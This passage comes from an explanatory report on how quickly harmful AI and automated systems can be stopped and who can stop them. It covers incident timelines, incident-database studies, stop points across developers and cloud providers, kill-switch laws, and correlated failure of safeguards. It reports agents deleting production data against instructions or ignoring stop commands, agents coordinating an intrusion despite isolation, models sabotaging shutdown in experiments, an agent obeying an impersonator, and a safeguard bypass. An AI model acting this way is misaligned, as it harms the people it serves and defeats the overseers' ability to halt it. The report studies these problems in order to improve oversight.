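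### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Fox News reported that a third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

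The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the British aircraft was lost at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, while returning to its base in Kuwait, and that both crew died. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the missile battery that shot it down had followed its self-defence rules and mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed.

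The battery's operators were newly trained and fired from 25 kilometres away, according to FlightGlobal. Parts of their communications system were still in transit, so the battery was working in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean cut off from other units rather than without people. If the interceptor averaged one kilometre a second, an assumed round number, it would have covered the distance in 25 seconds, leaving the operators less than half a minute after launch to change their minds.

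This case differs from the other two because the harm was a single event and people took part in the decision. Waiting also carried a risk, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the operators during a long check.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reported that the Board concluded in its summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The Board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. These identification problems limit how much giving operators more authority can help, because an operator who sees the same wrong classification on the screen has little reason to hold fire.

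Patriot could already be operated with a person in charge of each launch. A psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s describes both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode in an account published by the American think tank CNAS (2017). Switching modes doesn't give the operator more time or better information.

### Agents that delete data

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live production database that a company relied on, although the company's founder had repeatedly told it to change nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 695 published incidents. By its account, the founder learned of the deletion after it was complete. The paper doesn't report when the deletion began, how long it took or when he discovered it, so the case shows that an instruction failed to restrain an agent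 but not how fast the harm occurred.

A 2026 deletion comes with a time. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS, in an area meant for testing. It used an access credential that also had power over the live system, and deleted the production database and every backup stored at the same level in roughly nine seconds. (Why backups can disappear along with the original is the subject of a later section.)

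The deletion took nine seconds, probably too short for a person warned as it began to check it and cut off the agent's access. The interruption window could in principle have opened earlier. For instance, if a monitor had flagged the agent's use of a credential that didn't belong to its task, there might have been enough time.

Other deletions are slow enough to watch. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who saw an agent start deleting her e-mails in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process directly, it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. She had noticed the problem as it happened, so the delay came almost entirely from the failure of the stop commands. A late stop can still limit harm that accumulates, and hers saved the rest of the inbox.

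### Harm that nobody recognises for days

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, speed mattered less than recognition. About 105 hours passed between the agents' first full control of an outside machine and the end of their access, according to the TinyFish figure in the previous section. Perez, drawing on reports that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published in August, writes that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

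Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Adding the 105 hours, that was at least eight days after the agents first took over an outside machine. OpenAI was best placed to switch the agents off at their source, but throughout that time it did not know that it needed to.

Hugging Face's response also shows that people can sometimes stop an incident before they understand it. Its staff could close off access without knowing whose software was using it. Understanding the incident took far longer. The first public account, on 21 July, described a single system that had strayed from its task. The reports with the figures for 1,200 agents did not come out until 26 August.

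Faulty software can also cause harm before anyone knows there is something to stop. An agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds web applications, wrote a security check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the fault undetected, according to Wang and colleagues, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

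The table puts the main cases side by side. "Unknown" means that the accounts cited above do not establish a time.

| Case | First harmful action | First warning | Recognition | Stop | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | 8:01 a.m., by e-mail | Unusual position seen at the opening; time of diagnosis unknown | About 10:15 a.m. | Completed trades; loss of over $460 million |
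| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 04:09 UTC | Unknown | Unknown | 05:27 UTC | Cancelled operations and other lost services; most computers recovered |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Launch, shortly before 2:48 a.m. local time | Unknown | Unknown | None | Two deaths and the aircraft |
| Replit, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | After the deletion | None before completion | Unknown |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Start of a deletion lasting about 9 seconds | Unknown | Unknown | None before completion | Database and its volume-level backups deleted; later recovery unknown |
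| Meta director's inbox | Unknown | Visible while it happened | During the deletion; time unknown | After she reached her computer; time unknown | More than 200 e-mails |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | First full control of an outside machine (hour 0) | Time unknown; software scored the signals as minor | Time of detection unknown; source traced four days after the stop | About hour 105 | Extent unknown |

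These times measure different things. Nine seconds is the length of one destructive act, 45 minutes is how long Knight took to stop a repeated one, and 105 hours is mostly the time it took people to realise they had an intruder. Ranking the cases from fastest to slowest would therefore mislead. The harm at Knight became irreversible far faster than 45 minutes suggests, because each trade was complete almost as soon as the router sent the order.

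### What makes harm irreversible

Wang and colleagues point out that an undo function works only if the operation preserves whatever the reversal needs. A designer can't add what's missing afterwards. The cases differ in what was missing for a reversal.

Physical damage is the simplest kind of irreversible harm. Once the interceptor hit the Tornado, no command could restore the aircraft or its crew. A missile in flight may become impossible to stop well before impact.

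**Disclosure** usually becomes irreversible when the first copy leaves, even if nobody misuses that copy for months. Deleting the original does not reverse it. Someone used a request that looked like routine administration to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. The firm could limit later harm by changing a leaked password, but it could not change its customers' names or dates of birth.

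**Final settlement** makes a mistaken transaction binding. Knight's unwanted trades were with people who had bought or sold in good faith, and it got out of them by making further trades at its own expense. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker reached the control panel of a trading agent and made it transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $106,200. The instructions had sat in a queue that nobody looked at. Unlike a death, a loss of this kind can be compensated with money, if the firm survives and somebody pays.

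**Data loss** becomes irreversible when the last copy is deleted. While clearing the cache of a single project, Google's coding agent Antigravity ran a command that deleted a user's entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. With a separate, recent backup, the user could have restored it in an afternoon. How quickly a deletion becomes irreversible therefore depends heavily on whether someone set up backups long before it.

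**Spread to other systems** multiplies the work of repair. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file in one place, but people or automated tools then had to repair each computer that had loaded it. Lovable's faulty check caused the same problem in more than 170 applications. Such harm may be reversible on any one machine but still overwhelming in total, because the available staff can reach only so many machines in a day.

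An incident can also be reversible for one person and permanent for another. CrowdStrike's customers recovered nearly all their computers, but a patient whose operation the hospital had cancelled could not recover the lost day. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do. Nobody had asked for the stranger's approval, and when asked to undo the removal, the agent could not restore their place.

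It matters who decides what counts as irreversible, because an operator that considers only its own losses will tend to place the point of no return too late.

### How common are these cases?

The eight cases were chosen for being well documented or dramatic, so they can show that harm has happened too fast for anyone to intervene, but not how often. Wang and colleagues offer something closer to a count, though it also has limits for this question.

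The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which collect published reports of AI causing harm or controversy. They searched these by product name, tag and title and removed duplicates, which gave them 950 candidates. They excluded 255 in which the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents.

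The researchers derived twelve types of failure from the incidents themselves, starting with a random sample of 200 and revising the definitions more than sixteen times. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure types and was 0.95 for autonomy, which is good for judgements of this sort.

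Incidents were coded as low or high autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent made and carried out decisions while the person delegated, approved or observed.

The type closest to the timing test is "no timely intervention", in which the failure is visible but nobody has a meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect. It appears in 60 of the 695 incidents, or 8.6%. Of those, 54 are high-autonomy and 6 are low-autonomy.

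Every incident has equal weight, whatever its size. The deletion of PocketOS's database counts the same as an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played. The twelve counts add up to 1,142, but an incident can belong to several types, so the 60 may include incidents also counted under other types.

The 60 incidents are not a count of very fast harm, either. They include the export of 45,000 customer records, where the problem was that the agent did not pause for approval, regardless of how long the export took. Failures that went unnoticed are counted separately (152 incidents), as are failed attempts to stop or take over (42). Knight's unread e-mails and the Hugging Face intrusion would fit at least partly into those two categories, although in both cases the harm continued because nothing effectively stopped it sooner.

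The share is 22% (54 of 242) for high autonomy, compared with about 1% for low autonomy. Wang and colleagues explicitly draw no inference from the size of such differences, though it is plausible, given what we know about how these systems work, that more autonomous agents leave people less time to intervene. Journalists may also be more likely to report an agent that deletes a company's data in seconds than one whose user cancels a bad command.

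The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified.

The repositories also miss incidents. In one comparison, 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AI Incident Database incidents had "agent" in the title, and only 6 appeared in both. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The same calculation, 20 × 16 ÷ 6, gives an estimate of about 53 such incidents in total, compared with 30 in the two lists combined. The true figure is probably higher, because both repositories rely on published reports and will tend to find the same prominent cases. Neither list can include incidents that companies kept private.

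A larger problem is that successful stops seldom become incidents. If a supervisor cancels a bad transfer in time, there may be no loss to report. Perez's analysis of 1,213 AI incidents, which two language models coded, found no stop in roughly 80% of them. But repositories of harm would contain many failures to stop even if most attempts succeeded.

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many times the harm could have occurred, and that number is available for some of the older cases. Meyers told the House hearing that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or around 4,000 a year, and wrote in his testimony that the company had released such updates for a decade without a comparable incident. The failure rate was tiny, but the one failure crashed 8.5 million machines, so a long record of safe operation was a poor guide to how bad the first failure would be.

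Even the legal record doesn't show how often malfunctions like Knight's occur. The SEC (2013) described its order against Knight as the first enforcement action under a rule adopted in 2010, but regulators may take no action over a small malfunction, or may never hear of it.

The Patriot figures are based on far fewer cases. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that the two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot engagements during the main combat phase, which implies about 11 engagements. This fits Fox News's report that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Two errors in 11 engagements are compatible with an underlying error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, using a standard 95% confidence interval and treating the engagements as independent. The Army called the rate unacceptable, which was reasonable even without a precise estimate.

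Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents have no such denominator, because the repositories do not record how many tasks agents completed or how often a person stopped one in time. Companies that run agents could collect both numbers from their own logs, along with the times of warning, recognition and stop that are missing from much of the table.

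## Who is able and entitled to stop the system?

Measuring how long a stop takes is useful only if the person who recognises the danger can act on it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the staff who saw the attack could shut the agents out but could not switch them off.

An intervention right combines the legal authority and the practical access that a particular person or body needs to stop a system. People often have one without the other. A manager may have the authority to halt an agent but no password for the server it runs on. An engineer at the data centre may be able to cut off the server but have no right to do that to a customer. The person who first sees the danger may have neither authority nor access. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account.

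Older industries divide these rights too. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators". A worker who notices a leak has only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An employee who notices a problem still has to talk to the operator before the unit is shut down, which uses up part of the interruption window.

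Inspectors can have less direct power to stop work than the workers do. A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

### What a stop requires besides a switch

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a system depends mostly on institutions, although the phrase "kill switch" makes it sound like a piece of equipment. His framework has four parts. "Technical affordances" are what somebody can physically halt, where, how quickly and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is who may order the halt, and over whose objection. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies it. "Epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence is good enough.

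On an escalator all four are simple. There is a button, anyone may press it, a trapped rider is reason enough, and nobody needs expertise to recognise one. (People may still not press it, as at Davis station.)

In June 2026 all four were in doubt at once. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so its only technical means of complying was to withdraw both models from everyone. The government's authority was an export-control directive that it did not publish. Officials cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards as evidence. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. There was no procedure for deciding whose technical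 judgement should prevail.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

### When several companies run one agent

Usually one company develops an AI agent's model, another deploys it in a product or an office, and a third rents out the computers. Perez also separates the model from the program around it. The model only produces text, such as a request to make a payment, and the program holds the passwords and carries out the request. A model that writes "I refuse to shut down" has therefore not yet acted, and cutting off the program's access to an account will stop the agent from acting through that account, whatever the model writes.

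Suppose the payment agent has paid a supplier's invoice twenty times and has scheduled 200 more payments with the bank for midnight. A clerk at the supplier notices the duplicates but can't access any of the systems involved. The model's developer can refuse to answer the agent's requests, but sees only text and can't tell a duplicate payment from a legitimate one. The cloud operator can shut down the server, but sees only a customer's program running normally. The company that deployed the agent can revoke the agent's bank password, which prevents new payments, but the 200 scheduled payments stay in the bank's system until somebody with a separate login cancels them.

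Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent:

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What can continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
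| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with its earlier requests still in progress |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing chips, because export controls cover purchases and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects in outside systems |

None of these undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. The order also matters. Cutting the power is the most drastic stop, and doing it first may corrupt the logs that staff need to identify which payments to cancel, which can make the cleanup take longer.

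The list isn't complete either. In July, the OpenAI agents communicated through a shared store of software components they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to disrupt them, but only an operator who knew about it could have closed it.

Perez reviews experiments suggesting that a company can't rely on telling the agent itself to stop. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Those situations were contrived, but in a benchmark of realistic, harmless ones, the rate of resisting shutdown was still about 16%. Either rate is high enough to justify putting the stop mechanism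 where the agent can't reach it.

Some agents obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. So the system needs to check that whoever sends a stop command is who they claim to be and has the right to give it. That check takes time, and a company that leaves it out of its measurements will underestimate how long stopping takes.

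Coordination between companies is even slower when none of them can give the others orders. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later called it a coalition of the willing that couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would quit. Firms that share an AI deployment are in a similar position, since Perez found no law or framework that requires them to help one another halt it.

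European law may move the duty to act away from the company best able to act. Under the AI Act, a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's "provider". The original developer then stops being the provider, even if its servers still run the model. It must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help prove compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties don't fix the fragmented responsibility.

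### How Perez counted the stops

Perez's study of AI incidents, which found no stop in about four out of five, also recorded who had stopped the others and what had been missing. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, using the database's summary and up to eight news reports for each incident. They screened out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

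For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. They classified a stop as available and used, available but unused, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. "Possible but absent" covered technical gaps, where nobody had built a means of stopping the system, and legal gaps, where the means existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use.

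The models agreed on the screening in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on feasibility in 60%. Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Wang and colleagues' two human coders reached a kappa of at least 0.74 on every failure type. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the 60% raw agreement on feasibility is also low, and the claims about what was missing depend on the feasibility judgments.

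Perez settled disagreements between the two models by his own judgement, by six fixed rules, or by a convention meant to count against his argument. He registered this procedure publicly before applying it to the whole set, but by then both models had finished coding and he had already looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the coding of five.

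In 972 incidents (80%), the system was not stopped. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58, and courts 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Technical devices inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped only 32.

Perez counts some incidents as stopped even though the stop came too late to prevent the harm. He includes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which came after both crashes, and Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Yet when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, he coded no stop, on the principle that withdrawal after a completed harm doesn't count. It is hard to see a firm line between these cases. The 20% is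 best understood as the share of incidents in which somebody interrupted the deployment. The share in which they did so before the point of no return is probably smaller.

The sample is skewed the other way because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The database includes some near misses but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody can use it to estimate how often attempts to stop AI succeed.

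### What was missing

Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, 632 had no stop available, although one was possible. Perez attributes 506 of these to a legal gap and 126 to a technical gap. In the other 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. He found no case in which stopping was impossible in principle, but this standard is lenient, because a stop that someone could have built may still have come too late.

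Most of the legal gaps involve systems that are not agents. One example is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew for years. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. The table breaks down all 1,213 incidents by level of autonomy. The "available but unused" figure for each level is the total minus Perez's other counts.

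| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

When nobody stopped an agent, the most common reason in the coding was that an available stop went unused. This was the case in 47 incidents, while in 35 others there was no stop. The subtraction therefore qualifies Perez's conclusion that the technical capacity to stop is what agentic systems usually lack, which is true of the 35. The figure of 47 may be somewhat too high, because the two models often coded differently whether a stop was available or only possible, and unresolved cases were counted as available.

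"Agentic" also covers more here than in most discussion of AI agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 robots, only 6 software agents and 1 another kind of system. Some of the gaps have little to do with switches. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky. The car had a brake pedal but no device that could detect the lorry in time. Perez counts this as a missing technical stop, but it could equally be called a missing warning.

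The count of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to classify harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the reasoning that a duty to take the content down was missing. Perez shows that reversing the 78 cases in which this rule settled a disagreement would lower the legal share from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But both models cited the rule in their explanations for 249 of the 506. If all 249 counted as technical, which Perez says is a defensible view of many such cases, the legal share would drop to 41%.

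The reversal for agents doesn't depend on deepfakes, and a split of 30 to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. But Perez did not register this comparison as a hypothesis in advance, and the models disagreed more about how autonomous a system was than about most other points. The result is still a reasonable basis for asking whether an agent has a working stop at all before arguing about who may use it.

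### What the law requires

The stop-button rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the obligations for such systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Even then, the rule will cover only high-risk systems, which excludes many agents. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that pays office invoices probably falls outside both groups.

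Where Article 14 applies, the provider must build the system so that the people the deployer assigns to oversee it can stop it in a safe state. No public authority has any power over the stop control. The article sets no response time and doesn't itself require anyone to rehearse or time a stop. The provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation before sale. This may show that the design includes a way to stop the system, but it doesn't show that the staff on duty can use it.

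Other parts of the Act set slower procedures for stopping a system. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". The deployer makes that judgment itself, using the provider's instructions. When a national authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can give the operator up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days. These periods suit a biased hiring tool, but they are too long to prevent a loss like that of PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

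Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. These are the AI Act, two Chinese instruments, two Korean, one Californian and one Vietnamese. Only the AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence provide for halting a system in operation, as opposed to suspending a service or ending a licence. No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply on which an agent depends, and none provides for a halt at several sites at once.

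Korea's law comes closest to a public emergency power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But because any agency may ask, no particular one has to watch for the danger or keep a duty officer. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

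In their own policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit to delaying or withholding models under certain conditions, but Perez found no provision for halting a model that is already running.

His survey leaves out laws about activities that AI has entered, such as driving. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle, so governments can stop AI systems in more than three places. But a general power that fits software agents is missing. The United Kingdom, for example, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

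American law mostly requires reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what that authority should then do or gives it power to halt the model.

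Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the broadest American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. It has not become law. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

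The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from processing requests, restrict users' access to it, reduce its computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such measures after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.

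The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The larger daily fine is 4% of the minimum annual revenue at which the bill covers a company.

The bill specifies who may order what more precisely than the AI Act does. But a company would only have to act "as soon as practicable", which could mean a minute or a day. After an order, officials could check compliance through audits, operational data and on-site inspections. Those checks could confirm that the system had stopped, but if the mechanism was slow, officials would find out too late.

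| Provision | Who may stop what | Time allowed | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed) | Assigned overseers interrupt a high-risk system | None stated | Provider's documentation before sale |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (postponed) | Deployer suspends its own use | "Without undue delay" | Deployer notifies provider and authority |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Head of any central agency requests an emergency shutdown | None stated | None stated |
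| California AI Transparency Act | Provider revokes the licence of a customer who removed the ability to label AI content | 96 hours | State and local lawyers can sue the customer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Homeland Security orders a company to limit or halt its own system | "As soon as practicable" | Audits and inspections after an order |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developer shuts down its model and the derivatives it controls | "Promptly" | Developer states the shutdown conditions in advance |

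The only provision with a deadline in hours concerns missing labels on AI-generated content.

### Should a government have the power to order a shutdown?

Lieu, a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep a way of shutting down their systems, even as those systems begin to execute financial transactions or control transport. Moran, another supporter, presents the bill as stewardship and says AI should keep advancing as long as people can control it. By August, Lieu was pressing for the bill to pass within the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

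Perez's incident data give this some support. If agents often lack a working stop, a duty to build one addresses the right problem. But the bill would miss many of the cases behind that finding. Most involved vehicles and robots, and few of those are likely to run on a model that meets the thresholds.

The June dispute over Fable and Mythos is a stronger argument for the bill than the hacking. The government used an export-control measure to stop two models, without a dedicated statute, published reasons or a set procedure for restoring them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. The bill would provide part of that process. Orders would have to be proportionate, and a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days and go to a federal appeals court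 within 60 days. The order would stay in force during these reviews.

Critics doubt that the power would work in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The procedure supports his view, because somebody has to notice and report the incident, the Secretary has to determine that it qualifies and consult two other officials, and the company then has to carry out the order. Even if all of this took only the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had in June, that would be twice as long as Knight's whole incident.

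A slower emergency might leave enough time for an order, but the Secretary would also have to know which company to give it to. The Secretary would not have known this while the Hugging Face intrusion was under way.

Delay is a much weaker objection to the duty to maintain a stop, because a company can use its own controls without waiting for Washington. Thierer objects to that duty because he expects companies to meet the government's minimum and go no further, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could well happen if the rules require only that a shutdown function exist. Requiring companies to demonstrate a stop within a stated time would at least make the minimum useful. Reason's comparison with American drones, where years of approvals held back an industry, fits less well, because the bill as Anadolu Agency describes it doesn't make companies seek approval before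 releasing a model.

The bill also gives the Secretary no direct power over cloud providers or the services that carry an agent's requests, because it addresses the company that operates a model. It may not cover every model involved in the incident that prompted it. A covered company must offer the system to outside users and earn revenue from it, but one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. Whether that model counts would depend on how broadly officials define the technology.

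Disruption is harder to weigh. Withdrawing a popular model cuts off everyone who relies on it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The bill's graduated measures should help, because officials could restrict one capability or block one pattern of use before withdrawing the whole model. But this works only if the company has built controls that precise. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so an order aimed at foreign users led it to shut the model down for everyone.

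Perez, by contrast, criticises the bill for waiting until an incident occurs and for setting no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model disabling its monitoring, could precede any harm, so the wait may be shorter than he suggests. He would give the responsible agency emergency power over compute providers, model hosts and the gateways to an agent's tools, with written reasons, a short time limit and prompt review. That would extend the agency's reach, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one office and make a wrongful order more damaging.

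He also wants every party that must cooperate in a stop to be bound by an interruption plan before the system is deployed. Companies could write much of this into their contracts without waiting for Congress. For the payment agent, the plan would name the person at the bank who can cancel the midnight batch, and a drill at 11 p.m. would test whether that person answers the phone.

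## Why do separate safeguards fail at the same time?

A company that doesn't want to rely on one way of stopping its payment agent might use three: a second AI model that checks each transfer, a program that freezes the account when spending looks wrong, and a clerk on call. If each safeguard misses one bad payment in 100, multiplying those rates gives one in a million for all three. This calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail.

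Several safeguards can fail at once from a single cause, which is called common-cause failure. If the checking model, the freezing program and the clerk's alerts all run on one cloud account, locking that account disables all three.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. They divide a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that hit every channel at once, and they call the shared fraction beta (β). If a channel fails with probability *p* each time someone needs it, two such channels fail together with a probability of about

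β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers the shared causes. The second covers coincidence, when each channel happens to fail for its own reasons.

Suppose each of two stop channels fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 10% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.009², or about once in 925 demands. Two channels still fail about one-ninth as often as one, but joint failure is nearly eleven times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent.

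More than nine-tenths of those joint failures come from the shared causes, so further copies of the same channel add very little:

| Arrangement | Fails together, if independent | Fails together, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three channels, 10% shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,694 |
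| Two channels, 1% shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 |

Halving the shared fraction helps far more than adding a third channel. But these percentages are invented, and a company with a new set of AI monitors has few past failures to estimate its own β from. The model is also crude, because in it every shared cause disables all the channels, while a real one might disable two out of three.

### When the builder and the checker find the same things hard

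Two safeguards can fail together without sharing any equipment. In a 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee developed a probability model of how programs written separately by different people can fail on the same inputs. They attributed these shared failures to some inputs being hard for everyone.

Ghanem restates the model for a builder, which produces some work, and a checker, which looks for errors in it. For each situation *x*, *b*(*x*) is the probability that the builder makes an error and *t*(*x*) is the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over the situations that arise in use, the probability that an error gets past both is

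E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E means the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations in which the builder tends to make them. Anyone who simply multiplies the two average failure rates has left it out.

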